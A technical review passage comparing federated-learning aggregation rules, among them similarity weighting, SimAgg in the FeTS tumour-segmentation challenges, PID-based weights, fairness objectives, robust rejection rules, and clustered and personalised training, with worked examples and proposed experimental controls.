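With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, IDA beat FedAvg by 61 points, and a uniform average beat FedAvg by 62. Dropping FedAvg's weighting by dataset size was therefore enough to produce the whole gain, and IDA's distance weighting added nothing.

The table includes two pairs of methods that differ only in whether they use distance. IDA and the uniform average both ignore size, and IDA was better by 0.2 points in the first row and worse by 1.5 and 0.8 in the other two. FedAvg and the multiplied version of IDA both use size, and adding distance improved the results in all three rows, by 0.4, 4.1 and 59.3 points. Perhaps distance weights can offset harm that size weights cause and a uniform average avoids more simply, or perhaps FedAvg's run with 20 clients failed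 by chance. Either way, these results give no reason to prefer IDA to a uniform average.

*Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (November 2026) ran the same control much more carefully, but for a different kind of rule, UPGrad, which is meant to remove conflict between clients. Two updates conflict if their inner product is negative, meaning that they point in partly opposite directions. UPGrad replaces each client's update with the nearest vector that conflicts with no client's update, then averages the results. For example, if two clients send (3, 0) and (−1, 2), the plain average is (1, 1). These updates conflict, so UPGrad replaces them with (2.4, 1.2) and (0, 2), which average (1.2, 1.6).

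UPGrad is nearly the reverse of similarity weighting, because a client gains influence when other clients' updates oppose its own. In practice, it also shifted weight towards small clients.

To change as little as possible between runs, the researchers started UPGrad and FedAvg from the same model and the same division of the data, and used the same size-based weights for both. UPGrad's update was up to three times as long as the average, which would have acted like a higher learning rate, so they rescaled it to the average's length. As controls, they also ran the uniform average, rescaled in the same way, and FedAvg's update, turned by the angle UPGrad would have used but in a random direction.

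They used 20 clients at $\alpha=0.5$, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs (the Pets data). The gains are averages over ten random seeds, in percentage points:

| Rule | Gain over FedAvg, CIFAR-10 | Gain over FedAvg, Pets | Weight of the smaller half of clients, CIFAR-10 | Weight of the smaller half of clients, Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | – | – | 34% | 43% |
| UPGrad | 0.92 | 0.52 | 47% | 48% |
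| Uniform average | 0.96 | 1.37 | 50% | 50% |
| Random rotation | 0.17 | −0.01 | – | – |

The uniform average, which ignores conflict, matched UPGrad on CIFAR-10 and did clearly better on Pets. The random rotation had no detectable effect, so not every change to FedAvg's update would have helped.

Other results fit this explanation. UPGrad didn't help on a split with five equal-sized clients that had no classes in common, where conflict was greatest but size weights were already uniform. On CIFAR-10, its gain was 0.85 points at $\alpha=0.1$, where the largest client typically had about 40 times as much data as the smallest, and 0.06 points at $\alpha=10$, where the ratio was 1.5. But heterogeneity and the number of local steps also changed with $\alpha$, so this trend doesn't establish the cause. UPGrad and the uniform average might also reach the same accuracy for different reasons.

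UPGrad's gains also shrank when the training conditions changed. On CIFAR-10, its gain fell to 0.04 points when 10 of the 20 clients took part in each round. On Pets, the clients had skipped their last incomplete batch and gone through their images in the same order every round, so training never used 21% of the data. When all the data was used, FedAvg's accuracy rose by 6 points and UPGrad's gain fell to 0.07 points. The uniform average wasn't retested under those conditions, so its 1.37-point gain may not hold either.

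### SimAgg in FeTS 2021 and 2022

Similarity weighting has had its largest public tests in the FeTS brain-tumour challenges. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, in which the organisers fixed the segmentation network so that teams would compete on the federated part of training. Besides the aggregation rule, teams could change things such as which sites took part in a round and how much they trained. SimAgg first appeared that year, but *FedCostWAvg* (2021) reports the best performance of all teams for a method that gives more weight to sites whose loss has recently fallen.

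In 2022 the SimAgg group entered RegSimAgg. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* gives the official ranking, in which a lower score is better:

| Team | How it combined several weights | Sites in each round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLSTAR | Multiplied them | The 6 largest | 2.75 |
| Sanctuary | Multiplied them | Alternately all sites and all but the slow ones | 3.05 |
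| RoFL | Multiplied them, with an optimiser on the server | All | 3.35 |
| gauravsingh | Added them | 6 at random | 3.67 |
| rigg (FedPIDAvg) | Added them | Large sites dropped at random | 4.65 |
| HT-TUAS (RegSimAgg) | Added them | 4 at random | 4.69 |
| Flair | Used a different method | All | 5.85 |

RegSimAgg came sixth of seven. Its paper, *Regularized Weight Aggregation in Networked Federated Learning for Glioblastoma Segmentation*, reports third place, using the 2021 criterion with a weight of 6 on communication. The FedPIDAvg team also reports winning a challenge, though the official table puts it fifth. The scoring rule probably explains much of these discrepancies. FedPIDAvg's average Dice scores on the 570 test patients were 4 to 7 points higher than RegSimAgg's. (A Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is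 perfect.) RegSimAgg scored 0.69 on efficiency and FedPIDAvg scored 0.30. If higher is better, as in the later challenge, giving efficiency more weight moves RegSimAgg up.

The three best teams all multiplied their weights, while SimAgg and RegSimAgg add theirs. With addition, an outlier site with a lot of data keeps at least half of its size weight, but with multiplication it can lose nearly all of it. This difference might explain the ranking, but the teams also used different learning-rate schedules and different sites, and RoFL added a server optimiser. The organisers found that no single aggregation method stood out.

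Choosing sites at random also changes how much weight large sites get. In the 33-site version of the data, each site holds between 4 and 171 of the 1,251 training patients. If all sites take part, FedAvg gives the largest one 14% of the weight. If six are drawn at random, the largest site takes part in 18% of rounds and has a little over half of the weight when it does, so its average weight is about 10%. The organisers suggest that a shift like this towards small sites may be why sampling sometimes improved the model. An entry that samples sites and uses similarity weights therefore departs from plain size weighting in two ways, and RegSimAgg's paper doesn't compare the method with FedAvg under the same sampling.

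### FeTS 2024

Five teams submitted six methods to the 2024 challenge. The organisers, Linardos and colleagues, published the results in December 2025. The training data again came from 1,251 patients, with 219 more for validation and 570 for the hidden test. Teams could train on 23 sites that matched the real institutions, or on 33 sites made by splitting each of the five largest institutions into three by tumour size. The organisers retrained every method.

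For each test patient, they ranked the six methods on three regions: the enhancing tumour, the tumour core and the whole tumour. They did this once by Dice score and once by the distance between the predicted and true outlines. They also ranked the methods by convergence score, which is higher if a model reaches good Dice scores early in a simulated week of training. The final score is

$$R=\frac{1}{9}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{6} r_m+3\,r_{\text{conv}}\right),$$

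where $r_m$ is a method's average rank on each of the six segmentation measures and $r_{\text{conv}}$ is its rank for convergence. Speed therefore decides a third of the result.

| Method | Dice, enhancing tumour | Dice, tumour core | Dice, whole tumour | Rank, segmentation only | Rank, convergence | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPOD | 0.733 | 0.761 | 0.751 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HSimAgg with recommender | 0.682 | 0.716 | 0.738 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
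| FedPID | 0.722 | 0.748 | 0.754 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| HSimAgg with reinforcement learning | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.702 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Flair's clustering method | 0.658 | 0.681 | 0.651 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Federated Tick-Tack | 0.620 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The convergence ranks can be calculated from the published scores with and without convergence. The better HSimAgg entry finished second, ahead of FedPID, because it ranked two places higher for convergence, although its segmentation score was worse (3.116 compared with 2.809). Convergence had a weight of 3, but any weight above about 0.92 would have put HSimAgg ahead. The two HSimAgg entries also did better on the outline of the whole tumour, with average distances of 28 and 29 mm, compared with 31 mm for FedPID and 32 mm for FedPOD.

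The two HSimAgg entries show how much client selection may matter. Khan and colleagues used a recommender that rated each site by its Dice score, loss, participation frequency and total training time, and the server alternated between the top 20% and the bottom 20% of sites. The group's other entry used a similar aggregation rule but selected sites with reinforcement learning. The two entries differed by 1.4 to 3.6 Dice points. If their other settings were the same, selection alone caused this difference, which is a sizable fraction of the 1.3 to 5.1 points that separated the better entry from FedPOD.

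The training settings differed even more. The HSimAgg experiments used a learning rate of 0.00005 and one local pass per round, whereas FedPOD used a learning rate of 0.001, which is 20 times as high, and three or four passes, so neither entry's score can be attributed to its aggregation weights alone.

### PID-based weights and large sites

The other two leading methods take their name from PID controllers, which engineers use to keep a quantity such as temperature on target. A PID controller reacts to the current error (P), the error accumulated over time (I) and the rate at which the error is changing (D). Mächler, Grimberg and colleagues (2024), in *FedPID*, use a loose analogy. A site's weight is

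$$w_j=a\,\frac{s_j}{\sum_i s_i}+b\,\frac{k_j}{\sum_i k_i}+c\,\frac{m_j}{\sum_i m_i},\qquad a+b+c=1,$$

where $s_j$ is the number of examples, $k_j$ is the latest fall in the site's loss, and $m_j$ measures progress since the second round. FedPIDAvg, their earlier version, used the sum of recent losses for $m_j$, with $a=b=0.45$ and $c=0.1$.

In *FedPOD*, Kim, Yie and Lee (2025) set $a=0.2$, $b=0.7$ and $c=0.1$. They measure the loss before and after local training in the same round, so a site doesn't need results from earlier rounds. If three sites have equal amounts of data and equal $m_j$, and their losses fall by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 45%, 33% and 22%.

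The formula doesn't include distance from the average, so a hospital with unusual scans can get a high weight if the shared model fits them badly and local training improves it a lot. But a large local improvement can also mean that the site has moved far towards its own optimum, so these weights might increase client drift. The shares in the second term can also become extreme when losses fall at some sites and rise at others. If the losses fall by 0.2 and 0.1 at two sites and rise by 0.25 at the third, the net fall is only 0.05, and the shares become 4, 2 and −5. The published formulas have no safeguard against this, although the code may.

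In these papers, an "outlier" is a site with many scans, not one with a distant update. Sites with more scans take longer, and a round lasts until its slowest site finishes, so in most rounds *FedPIDAvg* (2023) dropped sites with more than twice the mean number of scans. FedPID lowered the limit to the mean but always used at least half of the sites. Both methods assume that the numbers of scans follow a Poisson distribution. With 1,251 scans at 33 sites, the mean is about 38, and a Poisson distribution would practically never produce a site with 171, so the assumption serves only to set a cutoff.

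FedPOD includes the large sites again, in every round, but each trains on only about the mean number of scans at a time. Smaller sites join at random and use all their scans. The site with 171 scans would train on about 38 in a round, which takes less than a quarter of the time and probably helped FedPOD's convergence score. The size term counts only the scans used in the round, so all the large sites get nearly the same size weight, which also moves FedPOD part of the way towards a uniform average.

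FedPOD's win shows only that a server can use large hospitals without waiting for them, so it is not evidence for keeping unusual hospitals in the federation. Kim and colleagues' comparison with FedPIDAvg is mixed, with FedPOD scoring slightly higher on Dice for the whole tumour and lower for the other two regions. The FedPIDAvg figures come from the 2022 challenge.

### The dispute over SimAgg

Linardos and colleagues attribute the 2024 ranking partly to SimAgg's assumption that local models resemble the average, which they criticise. They think methods based on this assumption favour high-performing sites, which may raise overall accuracy but disadvantage smaller sites. They also credit the PID-based methods with more stable learning. Both explanations are possible, but the challenge didn't test either. No entry switched from similarity weights to PID weights while keeping everything else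 fixed, and the published table has no results for individual training sites.

The SimAgg paper emphasises that the server does all the extra work, so hospitals can keep their training software, and that nobody has to choose a threshold for excluding a site. The server recalculates the weights every round, so a site that diverged earlier regains weight if its updates become more typical. According to the paper, the resulting model represents most of the participants well and outliers have little effect on it. The paper also suggests further study of performance on outliers, the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

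The two papers give weaker support for their claim that similarity weighting beats simpler rules. On the 219 validation patients, HSimAgg's Dice scores were 0.730, 0.742 and 0.822 for the enhancing tumour, tumour core and whole tumour, and RegSimAgg's were 0.735, 0.734 and 0.809. Neither paper gives a score for a model trained in the same way with plain averaging.

The same is true of the newest test. In their 2026 paper on DP-SimAgg, Khan and colleagues cite earlier work as proof that SimAgg outperforms FedAvg, including wins in "multiple benchmarking challenges". The official FeTS rankings for 2022 and 2024 contain no such win. They then measure what privacy noise costs SimAgg over 20 rounds:

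| Label | No privacy noise | $\epsilon=10$ per round | $\epsilon=1$ per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: necrotic core | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.636 |
| 2: swelling around the tumour | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.531 |
| 4: enhancing tumour | 0.790 | 0.796 | 0.527 |

These Dice scores follow the standard meanings of the labels. The abstract assigns the three scores in the last column to the enhancing tumour, tumour core and whole tumour, which would make the enhancing tumour the region least affected by strong noise, when by label it is the most affected. At $\epsilon=10$ the noise did not visibly lower the scores, but by simple addition the total $\epsilon$ over 20 rounds is 200, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare SimAgg with a private version of FedAvg or test the similarity weights separately from the privacy mechanism. Their results therefore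 show how SimAgg responds to noise, but not whether its weights help.

### Controls for a fair test

The right baseline depends on how a rule treats size. For IDA it is the uniform average, and for IDA multiplied by size weights it is FedAvg. SimAgg lies halfway between inverse-distance weighting and FedAvg, so it needs a control halfway between the uniform average and FedAvg:

$$w_c=\frac12\left(\frac1n+\frac{N_c}{\sum_i N_i}\right).$$

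This control is equivalent to SimAgg when all clients are equally far from the average. In the five-client example with half of the data on the outlier, FedAvg returns 3.5, the control returns 2.75 and SimAgg returns 2.4, so about two thirds of SimAgg's correction does not depend on distance.

All the weighting rules should use the same clients in every round, the same number of local steps and equally well-tuned learning rates. If the clients take different numbers of steps, FedNova should be one of the baselines, because inverse-distance weighting can coincidentally offset the effect of a fast client's extra steps. New weights can also make the average update longer or shorter, so one version of the test should rescale it to the baseline's length, as the UPGrad study did.

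A control like that study's random rotation could test similarity weighting. The server would calculate the similarity weights as usual and then assign them to the clients in random order. If the shuffled weights worked equally well, the gain could not come from identifying which clients were distant.

Repeated runs matter because the differences between rules are often about one percentage point. Researchers should run each rule with the same random seeds, which determine the initial model, the data split and the clients in each round, so that they can compare results seed by seed. In the UPGrad study, even the order in which the server added up the updates could change a result slightly, so the researchers fixed that too. Two gains disappeared when they changed the participation rate or restored the missing data, which is a good reason to vary such settings before trusting a small improvement.

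Finally, tests should report results for each client or site separately. FeTS 2024 averaged its ranks over 570 patients from 12 institutions, so an institution with few patients could do much worse under one rule without visibly changing that rule's score.

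## What lower weight costs clients with unusual data

The next Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge has a task in which some hospitals' data are unusual because of the patients they treat. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, October 2026) describes the design of the competition, which will take place in 2027. Besides outlining tumours, teams will train a model to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, which need different treatment. The training scans come from 26 sites with between 4 and 542 cases each. Sixteen sites have only gliomas, two have only meningiomas, and eight have both in very unequal numbers.

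If every site counts equally, the two meningioma-only sites have 2/18, or 11%, of the weight among the 18 sites with one kind of tumour. Under inverse-distance weighting, the two-group formula reduces their share to

$$\frac{(1/9)^2}{(1/9)^2+(8/9)^2}=\frac{1}{65}\approx 1.5\%.$$

Suppose some scans look the same whichever tumour the patient has, and are equally common at both kinds of site. For these scans, the lower weight would train the model to predict a 1.5% probability of meningioma instead of 11%. If the tumours look clearly different, the lower weight mainly slows learning about meningiomas.

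The 1.5% figure is idealised because it assumes that sites with the same kind of tumour send identical updates, and it leaves out the eight mixed sites. Of the 26 sites, 19 have fewer than 50 cases, so their updates will be noisy. If each update also has an independent random component as large as the difference between the two groups' updates, the meningioma sites keep about 8.5% of the weight. Either way, the data fit the FeTS 2024 organisers' objection that hospitals' models often don't resemble the average.

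A coordinate-wise median, one of three rules in the challenge's starter code, could be harsher on sites with unusual data. Of the 26 sites, 16 have only glioma cases, so their updates could override those from the other 10, as the updates from clients without rare digits did in the MNIST tests.

The scoring penalises a model that classifies meningiomas poorly. Balanced accuracy, which makes up 40% of a team's score, is the average of the fraction of gliomas and the fraction of meningiomas that the model classifies correctly. A model that always answers "glioma" gets a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Another 40% of the score comes from a measure that also allows for unequal class sizes, and the last 20% depends on how quickly the model improves. There are no results yet.

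### Giving poorly served clients more weight

Some researchers want the server to do the opposite of similarity weighting. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that weighting clients by the amount of data they hold, as FedAvg does, assumes that the finished model will be used on the same mix of data it was trained on. The training mix depends partly on chance, such as which phones are charging and online. In their example, most of the training data come from expensive phones that technical users prefer, but most of the phones that will run the model belong to other people.

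Mohri and colleagues therefore train for the worst possible mix:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w),$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. For any given model, the worst mix puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. If every mix is possible, the aim is therefore to make the highest loss of any client as low as possible.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a more flexible objective, q-FFL:

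$$\min_w\;\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

The gradient of this objective weights client $k$'s gradient by $p_kF_k(w)^q$. With $q=0$, this is the usual weighted average. With $q=1$, doubling a client's loss doubles its weight. As $q$ grows, the objective approaches that of agnostic federated learning.

In the earlier example, eight clients had their optimum at 0 and two had theirs at 10. The table shows the solution each objective gives when all ten start with equal weight.

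| Objective or rule | Final model | Loss of each of the eight | Loss of each of the two | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-distance weighting | 0.59 | 0.2 | 44.3 | 9.0 |
| Uniform average | 2.00 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 3.86 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 4.69 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| Agnostic | 5.00 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

When the model is at 2, each of the two clients has 16 times the loss of each of the eight. q-FFL with $q=1$ gives each of the two 16 times the weight of each of the eight, while inverse-distance weighting gives each a quarter of the weight. Both methods increase the average loss, but q-FFL benefits the two clients and inverse-distance weighting benefits the eight.

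On real data, Li and colleagues often improved accuracy for the worst-served clients at little cost to the average:

| Data | $q$ | Average accuracy, $q=0$ | Average accuracy, q-FFL | Worst 10% of clients, $q=0$ | Worst 10% of clients, q-FFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% | 87.7% | 43.0% | 69.9% |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1% | 66.5% | 15.9% | 23.0% |
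| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 39.7% | 42.1% |

The best-served 10% of clients lost 1.7 points on the vehicle data and 3.9 on Shakespeare. These drops are much smaller than those in the example, probably because one model could fit most of the clients reasonably well.

Li and colleagues also tried sampling all clients with equal probability. Compared with q-FFL, this made accuracy more even across clients on the training data but less even on the test data. They suggest that fixed equal weights lead to overfitting on clients with very few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss has fallen.

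Small clients are a problem for the agnostic objective too. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that its guarantee for new data depends on the size of the smallest client's dataset, so the guarantee is loose when clients have only a few hundred examples each. The smallest FeTS++ site has four examples. When there are many clients, Mohri and colleagues prefer to minimize the worst loss among groups of clients rather than among individual clients. Extra weight may also fail to help. When Naseer and Shoaib raised the weights of small clients, the worst client's accuracy did not improve.

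### High loss from bad labels

A client can have a high loss because its data are rare or because its labels are wrong. Nine of the ten clinics in the earlier example recorded a change of 0, and the tenth recorded 10. The agnostic objective leads to a model at 5, however many clinics recorded 0. If the tenth clinic's records are wrong and the correct value is 0 everywhere, this model has a loss of 12.5 at every clinic, compared with 0.5 for the uniform average.

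*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect using TERM, an improved version of q-FFL. They gave some clients random labels and tested the shared model on the others. On Fashion-MNIST with no random labels, accuracy was 90.9% for TERM and 91.1% for FedAvg. TERM's accuracy fell to 75.1% when 20% of the clients had random labels and to 63.7% when half did, while FedAvg's fell to 89.7% and 85.5%. In a further test, stronger settings of TERM increased the loss of accuracy.

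When weights rise with loss, one would expect the weight of a client with rare but consistent data to fall, because the model can learn to fit that data. The model can't learn a general rule for random labels, so a client that has them keeps its high loss and high weight.

### Which honest clients get rejected

A server that uses q-FFL can also reject suspicious updates before averaging, but q-FFL makes it harder to judge them by their length. In one common version, each client multiplies its update by $F_k^q$, where $F_k$ is its loss, and sends only the product. If $q=1$, a client with a loss of 4 and an update of length 1 sends a product of the same length as a client with a loss of 1 and an update of length 4. A long product may therefore come from an honest client that the model fits badly or from an attacker who has scaled up an ordinary update.

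In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked which clients three rejection rules exclude. In each round, 10 of 100 honest clients took part, along with four attackers, and each rule could reject up to four updates. The honest clients' data came from a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=1$. They tested seven attacks on four datasets with five random seeds. Over the first 300 rounds, they counted how often each rule rejected the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss, which q-FFL is meant to give more weight.

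H-nobs rejects the longest updates. BOBA and FUSE, the method Sun and colleagues propose, instead use trusted labelled examples to estimate the update each class would produce, and compare every client's update with mixtures of these estimates. BOBA requires the class proportions in a mixture to add up to one, but this no longer holds once a client has multiplied its update by its loss. FUSE requires only that no proportion is negative. It rejects four updates, starting with any whose proportions add up to far more than the median total, and then those that the mixtures fit worst.

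| Data | Rule | High-loss honest updates rejected, all attacks | Same, worst attack | Attackers' updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | H-nobs | 35.0% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
| | BOBA | 0.3% | 1.7% | 27.1% |
| | FUSE | 0.2% | 1.0% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | H-nobs | 35.7% | 91.7% | 61.1% |
| | BOBA | 5.6% | 21.7% | 36.8% |
| | FUSE | 1.7% | 5.7% | 96.1% |
| Handwritten characters | H-nobs | 24.0% | 70.2% | 66.1% |
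| | BOBA | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |
| | FUSE | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| News articles | H-nobs | 22.2% | 80.0% | 68.6% |
| | BOBA | 0% | 0% | 29.7% |
| | FUSE | 9.7% | 68.0% | 85.7% |

Rejecting four of the 14 updates at random would exclude 29% of each kind of update. H-nobs excluded a larger share of attackers than that, but it excluded honest clients with high loss about as often as random rejection would. BOBA rarely excluded these honest clients, mainly because it rejected few updates of any kind.

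FUSE did best overall, but it failed against one attack on the news articles. It detected every attacker under the other six attacks but none under ALIE, in which attackers keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Under ALIE, it rejected honest clients instead, including 68% of those with high loss.

FUSE does well because it compares each update with those produced by trusted examples, rather than with the average. A hospital with only meningiomas would send an update close to the one that trusted meningioma scans produce, so FUSE could accept it even if no other hospital had meningioma scans. But the server needs trusted examples of every class (20 per class in the tests), and the theory assumes that each class looks the same at every client, which isn't true for a hospital with an unusual scanner. All seven attacks in the audit altered the updates themselves, so it doesn't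 resolve the objection about bad labels.

The number of clients the screen rejects also matters. In a test on MNIST with one seed, Sun and colleagues kept this number at four while reducing the attackers from four to none. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of honest clients' fairness weight that survived the screen fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

### Clustered training

All these methods produce a single model. If clients need different models, the server can train one for each group of similar clients.

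*Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) starts with ordinary federated training. Once the shared model has converged, the server compares the clients' gradients by cosine similarity and splits the clients into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the highest similarity between any two clients in different groups. If the groups differ enough, it trains them separately and repeats the procedure within each.

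The server compares gradients after convergence because earlier gradients can point the same way even when the clients' data differ. In the example with eight clients at 0 and two at 10, the shared model converges to 2. The gradients there are 2 for the eight and −8 for the two, so their cosine is −1 and the split is obvious. At −20, where training might have started, the gradients would have been −20 and −30, with a cosine of 1. After the split, the two groups' models reach 0 and 10, and every client's loss is zero.

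The iterative federated clustering algorithm (IFCA), from Ghosh and Yin (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, trains several models from the start. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), a survey, gives the steps:

1. The server sends all $k$ cluster models to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data and chooses the one with the lowest.
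3. The client trains that model and returns it together with its choice.
4. The server averages the returned models separately for each cluster.

When clients are clustered, no client has to be close to the average of all clients, and a minority's data have full influence within its own cluster. Ghosh and Yin report gains of 5% to 8% over their baselines on versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with built-in clusters.

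IFCA can fail if its models start in the wrong places. Suppose the server starts two models at 12 and 20. Both groups of clients choose the model at 12, which then moves to their average of 2. The two clients at 10 are now 8 away from that model and 10 away from the unused one, so they never switch. Ghosh and Yin's guarantee requires a good starting point, though random starts with several restarts were enough in their experiments. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) instead groups clients by a similarity matrix before it sets up the models.

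The server also has to choose the number of clusters. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) compared IFCA with a method that doesn't need this number. On synthetic data with two clusters, both did about equally well when IFCA had the correct number. IFCA did much worse when there were five clusters and it had only two models. With too few models, unlike clients have to share one, and a small group may again be the minority in its cluster. The method from *Clustered Federated Learning* avoids choosing a number but only splits groups, so it can't reunite clients it has separated by mistake.

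Clustering shifts the risk of wrong records onto the tenth clinic's patients, but it doesn't show whether the records are right. Suppose the nine clinics get a model at 0 and the tenth gets its own at 10. If the rare variant is real, every loss is zero, while the best shared model has an average loss of 4.5. If the records are wrong, the nine clinics are no longer affected, but the tenth clinic's patients have a loss of 50. The average is then 5, compared with 0.5 for the shared model at 1. Clustering therefore lowers the average loss by 4.5 in the first case and raises it by 4.5 in the second, and most of the change in both cases falls on the tenth clinic's patients.

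### Personal models

A server can avoid fixed groups by building a different average for each client. In FedAMP, from Huang, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Cross-Silo Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, the server compares every client's model with every other. For client $i$, it computes

$$u_i=\sum_j \xi_{ij}w_j,\qquad \xi_{ij}\propto e^{-\|w_i-w_j\|^2/\sigma}\quad\text{for } j\ne i,$$

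with the rest of the weight on client $i$'s own model. The client then trains on its own data with a penalty for moving away from $u_i$. This is still similarity weighting, but the reference point is the client itself, so a client with rare data gives little weight to the majority instead of receiving little weight from it. Similar clients also become more similar as they train, which increases their weights for one another.

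Huang and colleagues tested three ways of dividing the data. In one, clients had IID data. In another, groups of clients had similar data, with 80% of each client's examples from its group's main classes. In the third, each client had only two classes and there were no groups. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, averaged over clients, each at the method's best round:

| Data | Each client alone | FedAvg | FedAvg, then local fine-tuning | FedAMP |
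|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 9.8% | 49.6% | 35.1% | 45.7% |
| Groups of similar clients | 40.0% | 35.2% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Two classes per client, no groups | 92.7% | 2.7% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The figures are directly comparable only within the same column, because telling two classes apart is much easier than telling a hundred apart. FedAMP beat fine-tuning by 4 points when clients had similar peers, but gave no advantage when they had none. With IID data, the single shared model was best.

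Ditto, the method that gave its paper its name, keeps one shared model $w^*$ but also trains a personal model $v_k$ for each client by minimising

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k-w^*\|^2 .$$

With $\lambda=0$ the client trains alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ it uses the shared model. FedProx has a similar penalty but averages the resulting models into one, while Ditto's clients keep theirs. Clients have to store their personal models between rounds, unless they train them only once at the end.

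For a simple estimation problem without attackers, the best value in the Li and colleagues analysis is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example, $n$ is the number of examples per client and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the clients' true values. If the two variances are equal, $\lambda$ should be 0.25 for clients with four examples and 0.002 for clients with 500. The formula assumes that the true values follow a bell curve around a common centre, so it may pull a client from a small, distant group too far towards the others.

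In the experiments, each client that had enough validation data used it to choose $\lambda$. The table gives the average accuracy for honest clients on a dataset of handwritten characters.

| Clients with random labels | FedAvg | Each client alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 77.3% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |

Personal models thus helped honest clients both with and without bad labels, which TERM could not do. When 20% of the clients sent greatly enlarged malicious updates, FedAvg's accuracy fell to 31.4%, while Ditto's was 61.3%, about the same as when clients trained alone. Simple fine-tuning of the shared model gives much of the same benefit. In a comparison on the same data, Ditto was only two or three points better than fine-tuning, both with clean labels and with half of the clients corrupted.

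In *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning*, Kundu, Wynter and colleagues (2020) proposed Fed+, which also ties personal models to a shared one but lets the server use a median. They were responding to failures in a task where clients learned to manage financial portfolios. Even without any bad clients, training collapsed under FedAvg, FedProx and two kinds of median, but not when each client trained alone. The collapses coincided with large jumps when clients replaced their own models with the shared one, so in Fed+ each client continues from its own last model.

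In the geometric-median version of Fed+, the shared model's pull on a distant client has a fixed maximum, while in Ditto it keeps growing with distance. The table shows the effect on the eight clients at 0 and the two at 10.

| Method | Model for the eight | Model for the two | Loss of each of the eight | Loss of each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform average | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 32.00 |
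| Correct clusters | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FedAMP, $\sigma=25$, penalty of 1 | 0.03 | 9.87 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Ditto, $\lambda=1$ | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| Fed+, maximum pull of 1 | 0.25 | 9.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Kundu and colleagues tested Fed+ on MNIST with black and white inverted in the images of one of ten clients, or ten of 50. Fed+ with a geometric median averaged about 91% accuracy in both cases, compared with 87% for Fed+ with a mean and 81% to 82% for SCAFFOLD's single model. But Fed+ with a coordinate-wise median reached only about 80%. These figures are averages over all clients, so the clients with inverted images may have gained less than the rest.

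### Too few similar clients

In the example, every client could also reach a loss of zero by training alone, because its data have no noise. When the data are noisy, similar clients do better by training together. Suppose noise shifts each client's own optimum by a random error with variance $s^2$. Training alone then gives an average loss of $s^2/2$, and $m$ similar clients that train together reduce it to $s^2/(2m)$. The group of eight clients cuts the loss to an eighth, the group of two cuts it to a half, and a client with no similar peers gains nothing from clustering. The clients with the rarest data therefore benefit least from a separate model, even though a shared one may fit them worst.

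The comparison in *COSMOS* (Rachmut, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does not settle this case. The method groups clients by their models' predictions on a shared pool of unlabelled images. For each group, the server trains one model on the group's average predictions and sends that model's predictions back, so clients never share parameters and can use different kinds of model. Someone has to choose how far apart two clients in a group may be, rather than the number of groups.

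Rachmut and colleagues tested COSMOS with 25 clients in five groups. Each group had its own fifth of the classes, and the researchers mixed a tenth of every client's data across all clients. COSMOS was more accurate than three other methods that share only predictions, on all four image collections. One of the three, COMET, also clusters clients, so clustering alone can't explain the result. COSMOS also trains large models on the server, which the researchers acknowledge as an extra burden. The test had no lone client with rare data. Under the method's clustering rule, a client too far from all others forms its own cluster, and its server model learns from that client's predictions alone.

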